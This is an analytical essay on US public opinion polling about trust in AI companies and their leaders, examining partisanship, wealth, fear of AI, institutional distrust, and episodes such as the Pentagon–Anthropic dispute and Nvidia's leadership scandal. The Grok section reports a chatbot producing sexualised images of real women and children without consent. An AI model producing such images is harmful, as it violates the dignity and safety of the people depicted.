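Republican distrust of technology companies is older than the current arguments about AI and has more to do with culture. Donald Kendal, writing in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, traces it to years of fights over "social media censorship and ideological activism". He also blames ESG, the practice of judging companies by environmental, social and governance standards, which he thinks strengthened a belief that unelected elites in technology and finance want to run the country. On this account, the danger of AI is that a few companies with progressive values will decide what people can read and say. Kendal wants the industry to commit publicly to free speech and individual liberty.

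One column can't show how many Republicans think this way, but Zuckerberg's ratings are a rough test of how much concessions on censorship help. In January 2025 he announced the end of fact-checking on Meta's platforms, which many conservatives regarded as censorship. A few weeks later, 34 per cent of Republicans viewed him favourably in Pew's survey, and fourteen months after that, 35 per cent did in YouGov's. He may have gained some Republican support between the announcement and Pew's survey, but there is no sign that he gained any later. Republicans who thought he was only following the change of government would have had little reason to trust him more.

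Democrats' objections are more economic. The Harris Poll attributes their growing scepticism largely to fears about lost jobs and the concentration of technological power in a few companies. This is the pollster's interpretation, and the firm sells reputation advice to companies. Its figures show a fairly modest partisan difference on jobs, with 40 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans expecting AI to harm their careers and wages, according to Axios.

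The parties differ far more about wealth. In YouGov's March survey, 82 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans wanted the federal government to reduce billionaires' share of the country's wealth, a 58-point gap that is almost as wide as the one for Musk. In the polls, some of the effect of wealth on trust may therefore look like an effect of party, and the published tables don't separate the two.

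The leaders' ties to Trump give Democrats a further reason for distrust. According to Barrow, Democratic candidates campaigned in 2026 against Musk, other technology leaders and AI data centres, and the party has promised to investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration. Campaigners were already working on the theme in March 2025, when Navigator Research's *Influence of Tech CEOs* (2025), a progressive polling group's guide for advocates, reported that voters liked Musk even less than Trump.

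The public is less united about these ties than Democratic politicians are. In September 2025 Trump held a White House dinner for technology leaders, including Zuckerberg and Altman. A poll published by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) found that a sizeable minority of respondents, 42 per cent, thought such events allow the companies to exert undue influence, though the group presumably wanted a majority.

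### How much distrust is left without party

Republicans rate Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg more favorably than Democrats do. We can roughly estimate how much of the dislike of each man depends on party by calculating how many Americans would dislike him if everyone answered YouGov's question as Republicans did.

| Leader | Unfavourable, all adults | Unfavourable, if everyone answered as Republicans did | Share of the dislike that remains |
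|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 53% | 16% | 30% |
| Bezos | 56% | 42% | 75% |
| Zuckerberg | 61% | 51% | 84% |

By this measure, party accounts for most of the dislike of Musk but only about a quarter of the dislike of Bezos and a sixth of the dislike of Zuckerberg. The figure for Musk is probably too low, because Republicans' affection for him is partly partisan. In April 2022, before he openly changed sides, 36 per cent of people with an opinion of him had an unfavourable one. Independents' ratings of all three men are close to the national average, but independents are an imperfect neutral standard because many of them lean towards one party and share its opinions.

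Party can't account for most of the low confidence in technology leaders as a group either. In Pew's survey of November 2026, 33 per cent of adults had confidence in them. Because of how Pew counts independents, each side makes up roughly half of its sample. If half of Republicans had confidence in the leaders, only about 16 per cent of Democrats could, since the average of 50 and 16 is 33. That gap of 34 points would be wider than the one for Bezos. Unless the parties are that far apart, most people in both lack confidence in technology leaders.

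Republicans' more general opinions are also consistent with distrust of AI leaders. In YouGov's March survey, 65 per cent of Republicans agreed that extreme wealth inevitably corrupts, and 60 per cent said the rich have too much political power, compared with 94 per cent of Democrats. Only 8 per cent of Republicans thought billionaires were more likely than other people to behave ethically, while 31 per cent thought they were less likely. Republicans are also uneasy about AI, although their party has embraced it. In a poll from around the start of June 2026, reported in YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 66 per cent of Republicans said AI is advancing too quickly, only 5 points fewer than Democrats.

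## Is the distrust about the leaders, or about AI and big business in general?

Wealth and party leave much of the distrust unexplained, and the rest may have little to do with the leaders themselves. People may fear AI and blame whoever builds it. Or they may distrust most powerful institutions, and so rate technology leaders as poorly as bankers, broadcasters and members of Congress.

A poll that measures only confidence in Sam Altman can't show whether people distrust him because of AI or because they distrust powerful business leaders in general. Suppose a bookkeeper has no confidence in him. If the reason is that she expects AI to take her job, she should have a better opinion of an equally powerful man who makes tractors. If she thinks everyone at the top looks after himself, she should distrust the tractor maker just as much.

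### Fear of AI

In June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports these results from a survey of 3,488 members of Pew's probability panel, conducted between 22 and 28 June. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has hardly moved since.

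Even more people think AI is moving too fast. In a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent held this view and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", a much wider gap than the 5 points YouGov found in June.

Most of this worry seems to be mild. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters around the start of March how they felt about 14 subjects, including people and groups. Some 26 per cent felt positive about AI and 46 per cent felt negative, and only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse net rating. But 22 per cent felt "very negative" about AI, compared with 35 per cent for the Democratic Party and 47 per cent for the immigration agency ICE.

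According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 79 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent. Only 27 per cent trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent.

Differences between age groups suggest that fear of AI is not the main reason for the distrust. In Pew's survey, 59 per cent of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, slightly more than the 55 per cent of people under 30. If fear were the main reason, older people should have less confidence in technology companies than young adults do, but Gallup's June poll showed that they have much more.

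The timing doesn't fit well either. Opinion of AI was about as negative in 2023 as in 2026, in both Pew's surveys and the Bentley-Gallup series (40 per cent of Bentley-Gallup respondents saw more harm than good in 2023). Yet the share of Americans with high confidence in large technology companies fell from 26 to 20 per cent over those three years. Fear of AI might take a few years to turn into distrust of the companies, but these figures don't show that it did.

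The explanation fits young adults better, since their concern about AI and their distrust of companies are at least growing at the same time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 to 55 per cent in Pew's surveys. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of under-30s who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 per cent in a single year.

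### Distrust of institutions

Young Americans also distrust their government. *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction* (Selker, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 Harvard Youth Poll, which covered more than 2,000 people aged 18 to 29. Only 15 per cent said they could usually or always trust the government to do what is right, a record low for a poll that has run for more than 25 years. Two-thirds thought selfish reasons motivate elected officials. Half agreed that people like them have no say in what the government does, up 15 points from 2017.

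Between 19 and 35 per cent of young adults trusted each of the nine executives in CNBC's survey to act responsibly on AI, which is fairly high by comparison. Harvard set a higher bar by asking about trust "all or most of the time", so the figures don't show that young people trust the executives more than the federal government, but they do make it hard to argue that the executives are uniquely distrusted.

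But young adults don't distrust every institution. The table covers ten of the 17 institutions in Gallup's June 2026 poll and gives the share of each age group with very little confidence in each one.

| Institution | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 56% | 27% | 29 points |
| Big business | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
| The presidency | 66% | 41% | 25 points |
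| Television news | 64% | 41% | 23 points |
| The military | 29% | 7% | 22 points |
| Banks | 30% | 16% | 14 points |
| Congress | 57% | 51% | 6 points |
| Public schools | 33% | 32% | 1 point |
| Organised labour | 19% | 24% | −5 points |
| Higher education | 19% | 25% | −6 points |

Of the 17 institutions, technology companies had the widest difference between younger and older people's opinions, although the differences for big business and the presidency were close enough that the ranking could be due to chance. Young people's opinion of trade unions and universities was not lower, so a general habit of distrust doesn't explain the pattern. Fear of AI probably doesn't explain it either, because young people also had a low opinion of the military and television news. The pattern looks more like a dislike of large companies and people in authority that is among the strongest for technology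 companies.

Independents have also become more hostile to big business. Axios (2026) reported that 40 per cent of them named it as the top threat in a December 2025 Gallup poll, up from 26 per cent in 2016. Democrats usually feel more threatened by business under a Republican president, but independents' answers had changed little in earlier years. Gallup's Jeffrey Jones suspected that Donald Trump's unusual dealings with companies, such as taking government stakes in them, contributed to the increase.

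Few people trust politicians to handle AI any better. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, far more than chose either party. CBS News found that majorities in every age group doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

### Why parallel trends don't show the cause

If fear of AI and distrust of technology companies had risen together every year, the fear might have caused the distrust. It might equally have been the other way around, since a technology seems more dangerous when people don't trust those who control it. A weak job market or a sour political mood could also have caused both, or they could have risen for unrelated reasons.

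Such trends can be misleading, as confidence in the medical system shows. The table lists Pew's figures for concern about AI next to the share of respondents in Gallup's yearly polls who had high confidence in each of two institutions.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | High confidence in large technology companies | High confidence in the medical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 29% | 44% |
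| 2022 | 38% | 26% | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% | 26% | 34% |
| 2024 | 51% | 27% | 36% |
| 2025 | 50% | 24% | 32% |
| 2026 | 52% | 20% | 28% |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of figures move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (exactly in step). Across these six years, concern about AI has a correlation of −0.58 with confidence in technology companies and −0.83 with confidence in the medical system. Six yearly figures with a trend will correlate strongly with almost anything else that has a trend, and this is a far likelier explanation than fear of AI reducing confidence in medicine more than confidence in the companies that build AI.

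### Surveys that ask the same people

Asking the same people about AI, the companies and other institutions is more informative. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults. The sample was recruited through commercial online panels between May and July 2023 to match the census on age, education, income and other traits.

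The researchers combined three questions into a score for trust in AI companies: how much respondents trusted the companies, whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety before profit, and whether they thought an AI's creators can control it. Trust in AI was the average of respondents' ratings for chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. A single question measured trust in governments. To measure perceived risk, the researchers asked whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm respondents, other Americans or future generations.

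Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that two measures have in common.

| Measure | Correlation with trust in AI companies | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | 0.68 | 46% |
| Trust in AI | 0.67 | 45% |
| Perceived risk of AI | −0.39 | 15% |

People who distrusted AI companies also tended to distrust governments, about as strongly as they distrusted AI. Their fear of harm from AI predicted their opinion of the companies much less well.

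The three measures overlap, so their shares can't be added up. Bullock and colleagues built their own models to predict support for slowing down or banning AI, but their published correlations are enough to calculate a regression for trust in the companies. With every measure in standard deviations from its average, the best prediction is:

trust in AI companies ≈ 0.42 × trust in governments + 0.36 × trust in AI − 0.10 × perceived risk

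This equation accounts for about 57 per cent of the variation in trust in the companies. Leaving out perceived risk lowers the figure by only about 1 point. Part of the other 43 per cent is noise, because people answer survey questions somewhat inconsistently. The trust score's reliability of 0.76 implies that noise makes up about 24 per cent of the total variation. That leaves roughly a fifth for everything else, including opinions about the companies in particular.

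The estimate is rough, partly because respondents rated companies and governments in the same set of questions, as "parts" of AI systems, which encourages similar answers. The correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with a broader government score, but two of that score's three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which isn't the same as trusting them. The survey also took place three years before most of the polls about the leaders.

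The same survey gives another reason to doubt that people distrust the companies only because they fear the technology. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents gave large language models an average rating of 3.99, AI companies 3.42 and governments 3.09. The scales were labelled differently, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to have trusted the products somewhat more than their makers. Opinion of the products was also poor by February 2026, when YouGov (2026) found that 58 per cent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, although 63 per cent had used it.

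*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) distinguishes trust in a technology, which depends mainly on how well it works, from trust in its developers, which depends on their intentions and values. In the terms of Mayer and his colleagues, users can see a chatbot's ability without learning anything about Altman's benevolence. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues that trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators are "not interchangeable", and questions whether trusting institutions leads people to trust AI.

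Personality could also be a common cause of all these attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a research review, cites evidence that people who trust others more also trust AI more. Someone who is wary of strangers may give AI, Altman and Congress low ratings even if none of those opinions influenced the others.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Stockholm University asked people in several countries how much confidence they had in their government, the United Nations and technology companies, and how much they trusted other people, all on seven-point scales. Comparing people who are equally trusting in general could help to separate people's general disposition to trust from their opinions of companies. It would still not show whether distrust of companies causes fear of AI or the reverse.

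### What an experiment would have to vary

To learn whether fear of AI increases distrust of the leaders or the reverse, researchers would have to change one attitude and see whether the other changes too. They could show a random half of a sample a news report about AI replacing office workers that mentions no company or executive, then ask everyone how much they trust technology leaders. In a second sample, a random half would read about a technology executive who broke a promise unrelated to AI, and everyone would rate the dangers of AI. If only the first report changed people's answers, that would be good evidence that fear of AI increases distrust of the leaders and not the other way round.

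A different experiment could separate AI from power. Each respondent would read about one invented chief executive, who runs either an AI company or a tractor maker, and either a giant firm or a small one. The descriptions would otherwise be identical. Suppose that trust came out like this:

| | Giant firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | 30% | 50% |
| Tractor maker | 35% | 55% |

Working in AI would then lower trust in an executive by 5 points, and running a giant firm would lower it by 20. A sample of about 3,000 people would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. The study would have to use invented executives, because answers about real ones would also reflect their politics and personal history.

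*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compares how students and staff see ChatGPT and their university's own chatbot. The university's chatbot has its own design, and the university's website explains how it works, so any difference in trust could come from those features. A cleaner test would give everyone the same chatbot and change only the name of the company behind it.

### The part peculiar to technology leaders

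Pew's November 2026 survey comes closest to such an experiment, because it randomly assigned some respondents to rate technology leaders and others to rate business leaders. About 67 per cent had little or no confidence in technology leaders, compared with 62 per cent for business leaders. By that standard, more than nine-tenths of the low confidence in technology leaders matches what Americans feel towards business leaders in general. Allowing for sampling error, the extra distrust is between about 1 and 9 points, or at most about an eighth of all the low confidence in technology leaders.

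Confidence in big business rose slightly in Gallup's polls as AI spread, from 14 per cent in 2023 to 17 per cent in 2026. It should have fallen if fear of AI were also lowering trust in business leaders generally, which is possible because many kinds of business now use AI to save on staff. Comparing technology leaders with business leaders may still understate the distrust specific to technology leaders, because some respondents who rated "business leaders" were probably thinking of Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos.

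The extra distrust has probably grown since 2024. Confidence in technology companies has fallen by 7 points since then, while Gallup's average for 14 other institutions has fallen by only 1. However, the medical system and the police had similar drops, of 8 and 6 points. The extra distrust is also much larger for some individuals than for the group. Mark Zuckerberg is much less popular than Warren Buffett, for example, and a general dislike of big business can't explain that difference.

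## Do the leaders' own words and actions change how far they are trusted?

Leaders' words and actions sometimes change how far they are trusted, but the best-documented cases concern Elon Musk's politics rather than a leader's work on AI. Many Reform UK supporters turned against Musk after he withdrew his support for their party's leader, and some Republicans did the same when he quarrelled with Donald Trump. The AI episodes of 2026 provoked strong reactions, but polls show hardly any change in trust.

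To show a change in trust, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after an event. A single poll after the event only measures the reaction, and someone disgusted by what a leader did may have distrusted him just as much a month earlier.

| Episode | What polls or reporters recorded | Comparable earlier reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Agreement with the company | None | A reaction |
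| Grok makes sexualised images, January 2026 | Opinion of such images, and Musk's favourability | Musk's favourability in November 2025 | No clear change |
| Musk v. Altman trial, April 2026 | Prospective jurors' opinions of both men | None | Opinions older than the trial |
| Jensen Huang leaves Nvidia and returns, November 2026 | Opinion of his return, and Nvidia's brand image | Nvidia's brand image only | A fall for the company, a reaction to Huang |

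### Anthropic's refusal

In late February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic still refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Officials also threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Hegseth made that declaration on 27 February, in a statement that Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, considers an attempt to destroy the company. OpenAI soon announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and Anthropic sued the government in March.

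On 25 February, two days before the dispute came to a head, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. The foundation's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 56 per cent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12 per cent had heard a lot. Among those who knew of it, 50 per cent called penalising Anthropic government overreach, and 35 per cent thought it necessary for national security.

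A month later, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults record spoken answers to questions about AI, then transcribed and sorted them. Its report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), describes "genuine praise across party lines" for Anthropic's refusal. The praise is telling because people offered it unasked. The interviewers had described the refusal and OpenAI's deal, then asked what people thought of AI being used in war. But Slingshot doesn't give a percentage for the praise, and its summary of the dispute left out the government's side.

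"Across party lines" can also suggest more agreement than there was. Change Research gave 1,541 registered voters both sides' arguments between 8 and 12 March, and 47 per cent sided with Anthropic and 31 per cent with Hegseth (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026). Democrats backed Anthropic by 78 per cent to 4, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62 per cent to 14. Slingshot could easily have heard praise for Anthropic from some Republicans even if most disagreed with it.

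Republicans' answers varied enormously with the question. The campaign group Demand Progress published another relevant poll in March, which Data for Progress conducted.

| Source | Question | Republicans who took the companies' side |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Do technology companies have a responsibility to limit the use of their products, even if the government disagrees? | 65% |
| Demand Progress | Should the government be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data? | 52% |
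| ITIF | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict military and surveillance uses, or have to give the military full access? | 43% |
| Change Research | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 14% |

Republicans seem to have agreed with much of Anthropic's principle until they had to choose between the company and a member of Trump's cabinet. Taking their cue from the party would produce this pattern, but some Republicans may also have changed their minds between February and March, or found Hegseth's argument persuasive once they heard it. Trump voters who added comments in Change Research's poll often argued that a company that takes government money should let the government use its technology freely.

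None of these polls had measured trust in Anthropic or Dario Amodei before the refusal, so they can't show whether the refusal raised it. In a CNBC poll in August, about three-quarters of young adults said they didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI. The two findings can both be true, even though they seem to conflict.

The main reason is probably that few people know Amodei. Half of American adults didn't recognise his name in April, and CNBC's poll apparently made everyone choose between trust and distrust. Slingshot's respondents, by contrast, had just heard what Anthropic had done. Many of CNBC's respondents probably hadn't heard of the refusal or didn't connect it with Amodei.

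People can also approve of a decision without trusting whoever made it. In the Morning Consult survey, 67 per cent of adults said technology companies have a responsibility to limit the use of their products. Yet only 14 per cent picked AI companies as the group they trusted most to make decisions about AI, the same share as picked the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first, with 22 per cent. Anthropic's refusal was good evidence of integrity, since it put a large contract at risk, but it was weaker evidence of whether the company would use its own power for the public's benefit.

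Whether a survey asked about a company or its chief executive may also matter. Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies for reputation in the spring, among people who knew it. The effect of the samples' difference in age is harder to judge, because none of the spring results above reports young adults separately.

Amodei may have lost some goodwill by August. In July much of the industry signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei published a defence of its position. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the defence looked self-serving, and in *Dario takes it on the chin* he judged that most of the goodwill from the Pentagon dispute had gone. His evidence was mainly the reaction of people in and around the industry, along with a poll of his followers that he called unscientific. Business customers kept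 paying premium prices for Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The quarrel over model weights is unlikely to have moved many Americans if most of them had missed the public fight with the Pentagon.

### The Grok images

Around the start of January 2026, users were getting Musk's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people. Slingshot Strategies asked people about the scandal, telling them that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million such images of women, many without their consent, and over 23,000 of children. The most common response, at 34 per cent, was outrage and disgust, and many people blamed Musk personally. Another 13 per cent hadn't heard about the scandal. Slingshot found that the reaction was more visceral than on any other subject and cut across the usual divisions.

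In a YouGov survey of 1,133 adult citizens between 8 and 10 January, 80 per cent said AI tools should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of real adults, and 90 per cent said the same about images of children. Democrats and Republicans differed by only 3 points on images of adults.

Musk's own ratings barely moved. YouGov put his net favourability at −18 in November 2025, −20 during the scandal and −16 in March 2026. Two samples of this size can differ by up to about 10 points by chance, so the scandal may have lowered his rating by a few points without the polls detecting it, but a collapse would probably have shown up. The polls measured how much people like Musk in general, so trust in him on AI could have fallen further.

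One possible reason is that most people had already made up their minds about Musk. In the January poll, 36 per cent picked "corrupt" from a list of words that might describe him, and 33 per cent picked "an innovator". Slingshot found that people's opinion of Grok depended more on how they already felt about its owner than on the product. Critics who were appalled by the images had little trust in him left to lose, and admirers could be appalled and still like him for his rockets.

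### Prospective jurors in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's founding principles by turning it into a for-profit business and taking billions of dollars from Microsoft. The court summoned about 100 potential jurors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* (2026). Weeks earlier, police had arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.

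Most of the prospective jurors' opinions of Musk and Altman were negative or neutral, and several people were especially hostile to Musk over his work for the Department of Government Efficiency (Bloomberg Government, *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine*). One called him a "world-class jerk", and others worried that AI would replace jobs (Atkins, 2026, *Musk-OpenAI Jury Picked As Tech Billionaire Faces Juror Heat*). The judge remarked that people don't like Musk (Kohlmaier, 2026, *Court needs a jury, but nobody likes the Tesla boss*).

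Courts draw jury pools largely at random, which is an advantage over opt-in survey panels. But the San Francisco Bay Area votes heavily for Democrats, and prospective jurors who want to avoid weeks of service have a reason to criticize the plaintiff or defendant.

The jurors expressed their hostility before hearing any evidence, so it can't have come from the trial. Prospective jurors had also shown strong feelings about Musk in earlier cases. In a case earlier in 2026 about his purchase of Twitter, the judge dismissed nearly 40 people who said they couldn't set aside their biases (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s Twitter Trial Gets Jurors Who Can Set Aside Feelings*). Three years before, at a San Francisco trial over his tweets about Tesla, some prospective jurors had expressed extreme misgivings about him and others extreme enthusiasm (Fortune, 2023).

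A pollster would need ratings from before and after the trial to learn whether it changed opinion. Verasight finished its poll on Musk and Altman four days before jury selection, so repeating the same questions after the trial would give a fair test.

### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after allegations of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese asset. Huang disputes the suspicion about her. Trump argued publicly for his return, according to Newsweek's *Would Jensen Huang Have Been Reinstated If He Was a Woman?* (2026). Nvidia's board rehired him on 23 November.

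Most Americans took the allegations seriously. YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair* (2026) reports that 54 per cent thought the affair had compromised national security and 17 per cent thought it hadn't, in a poll of 1,628 citizens conducted from 13 to 16 November (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

On the day Huang returned, YouGov asked people whether they approved (YouGov, *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang*, 2026). The question mentioned his resignation but not the reason for it or Trump's role, so respondents who hadn't followed the story had little information to judge by. A fuller poll from 27 to 30 November found that about twice as many Americans called the reinstatement a bad idea as a good one (YouGov, *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was*, 2026). Sixty per cent disapproved of Trump's involvement,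 and 19 per cent approved.

Trump's involvement makes it hard to tell from these answers what people think of Huang. A Democrat might object to any president choosing a company's chief executive, and a Republican might defend the return out of loyalty. In Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal*, a survey of 1,121 likely voters, 32 per cent thought the administration was justified in pushing for the return and 48 per cent did not. Rasmussen's question was about the administration's conduct, so it is even weaker evidence about trust in Huang.

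The scandal did damage Nvidia. YouGov tracks opinion of brands daily, and its *Huang out* reports that the company's image worsened after the allegations. The tracking measured opinion of Nvidia rather than of Huang himself. Nearly half of Americans hadn't known who Huang was in April, so many must have learned his name from the scandal.

### Warnings about AI

Technology leaders often warn that their own products could do great harm. A listener might take such a warning as candour from someone who knows the technology, a sales pitch for its power, a threat to the listener's job, or all three.

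Interviewers told Slingshot's respondents that an AI executive (Amodei, whom they didn't name) had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. When asked how this forecast made them feel about AI, 48 per cent expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing jobs. Because the question was about AI, the answers don't show whether respondents trusted the executive more or less for making the forecast.

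Musk's warnings give a little more evidence on whether warning about AI affects trust in the person giving the warning. Slingshot quoted him calling AI more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risk. Many found the warning convincing, but a majority didn't trust him. Several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited than most to handle it. Slingshot didn't ask the same question of a group that hadn't heard the warning, so the results can't show whether it changed anyone's trust.

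The suspicion of salesmanship has some basis. Warnings can be self-serving because they make AI companies seem more valuable and powerful, a criticism that 404 Media attributes to many of the industry's most vocal critics. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt them, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

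A warning is better evidence of honesty when it goes against the speaker's interests. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both softened their message about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Amodei began to describe AI as a multiplier of output. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but a suspicious listener will notice that the change came as his company was preparing to sell shares.

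The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei's warnings for much of the public's hostility to AI. The timing of Amodei's job forecasts doesn't support this well, because concern about AI in Pew's surveys jumped between 2022 and 2023, before he made them, and has hardly moved since. However, leaders were already issuing other warnings in 2023, including a statement Altman and Amodei signed that May comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT had also just become popular, so the effect of the warnings can't be separated from the effect of people's first experience with it.

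Researchers could isolate the effect by randomly assigning people to three groups. One would read a job forecast from an AI executive, the second would read the same forecast from a labour economist, and the third would read no forecast. Everyone would then rate their trust in AI company leaders. If trust were higher in the first group than in the other two, it would mean that people reward candour. If it were lower only in the first group, it would mean that people hold the forecast against the executives who make it. If it were equally low in the first two groups compared with the third, it would mean that the forecast itself lowered trust, whoever made it.

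### How the leaders explain the distrust

Amodei answered Baker in a post on X in August 2026. He called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and denied that he or any other leader was its main cause. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this suspicion went back decades and AI was only its latest target.

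His account fits part of the evidence. People who distrust AI companies also tend to distrust governments, and most of the low confidence in technology leaders matches how Americans feel about business leaders in general. But an old and general suspicion can't by itself explain why most Americans in 2015 thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, or why that opinion worsened so quickly over the next four years.

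Critics blame the companies' conduct. Days before Amodei's post, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay promising AI that would put power in people's hands. Russell Brandom, TechCrunch's AI editor, replied that the essay showed "how the trust was lost in the first place" (Common Dreams, 2026). He thinks people who have lived with social media have good reason to doubt a new promise from the man who runs Facebook. A court had recently ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion over harm to children and teenagers, and late in August the company agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle another case about young users, according to The News International.

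Marcus thinks Altman lost trust by being dishonest, and Amodei by being too sure of himself and misjudging his audience. These are opinions, and because so many Americans can't identify either man, such faults can explain the distrust only among people who follow the industry closely.

Amodei said it was fair to criticise AI companies, including his own, for not yet delivering on their big promises. He argued that "actually curing cancer" would win people back, but that no marketing campaign would.

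A cure might not be enough to earn trust, because Amodei's remedy mostly addresses the leaders' ability, which the public doubts least. In Pew's 2019 survey, respondents rated technology leaders far higher for building useful products than for caring about people. Wider use of AI hasn't brought much trust in it so far either. Fortune (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as more of them used it. A cancer drug would be a far greater benefit than a chatbot and could change how people see its makers' motives as well as their skill, though that would probably depend on who could afford the drug.

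## Does distrust of the leaders lead to regulation of AI?

People who distrust AI companies are more likely than others to want AI slowed down, but what they want is only loosely connected to what becomes law. Distrust leads to regulation only if people who distrust the companies want rules and legislators act on their wishes. Either condition can fail. A teacher who thinks Mark Zuckerberg doesn't care about her pupils may oppose regulation because she trusts Congress even less. Or she may want strict rules for AI but still choose her senator for his views on food prices.

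### Distrust and the wish for rules

Bullock and colleagues also used their 2023 survey of American adults to test whether trust in AI companies predicts support for restrictions. Their trust score used three questions. One asked respondents to rate their trust in the companies from 1 to 7. The other two were about putting safety before profit and controlling AI, and for these "no" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

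The researchers measured support for slowing AI and for bans, using three statements for each, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements about slowing AI covered public campaigns and government regulation. The statements about bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans, both a little above the neutral point of 4.

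They then built a statistical model in three steps, starting with traits such as age, sex, income, education and politics, then adding the trust scores, and then perceived risk from AI. The table shows the results of the last two steps. Each figure is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the measure on the left, with the model's other variables held constant.

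| Measure | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in governments | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk of AI | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

People with less trust in the companies were more supportive of slowing AI down, but the difference was modest. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation (1.83 points) lower would be expected to score about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale of support for slowing AI (0.27 × the standard deviation of support, 1.56 points). Among people who saw equal risk in AI, that difference falls to about 0.2 points, and the link between distrust and support for bans, at 0.05, is too small to distinguish from zero.

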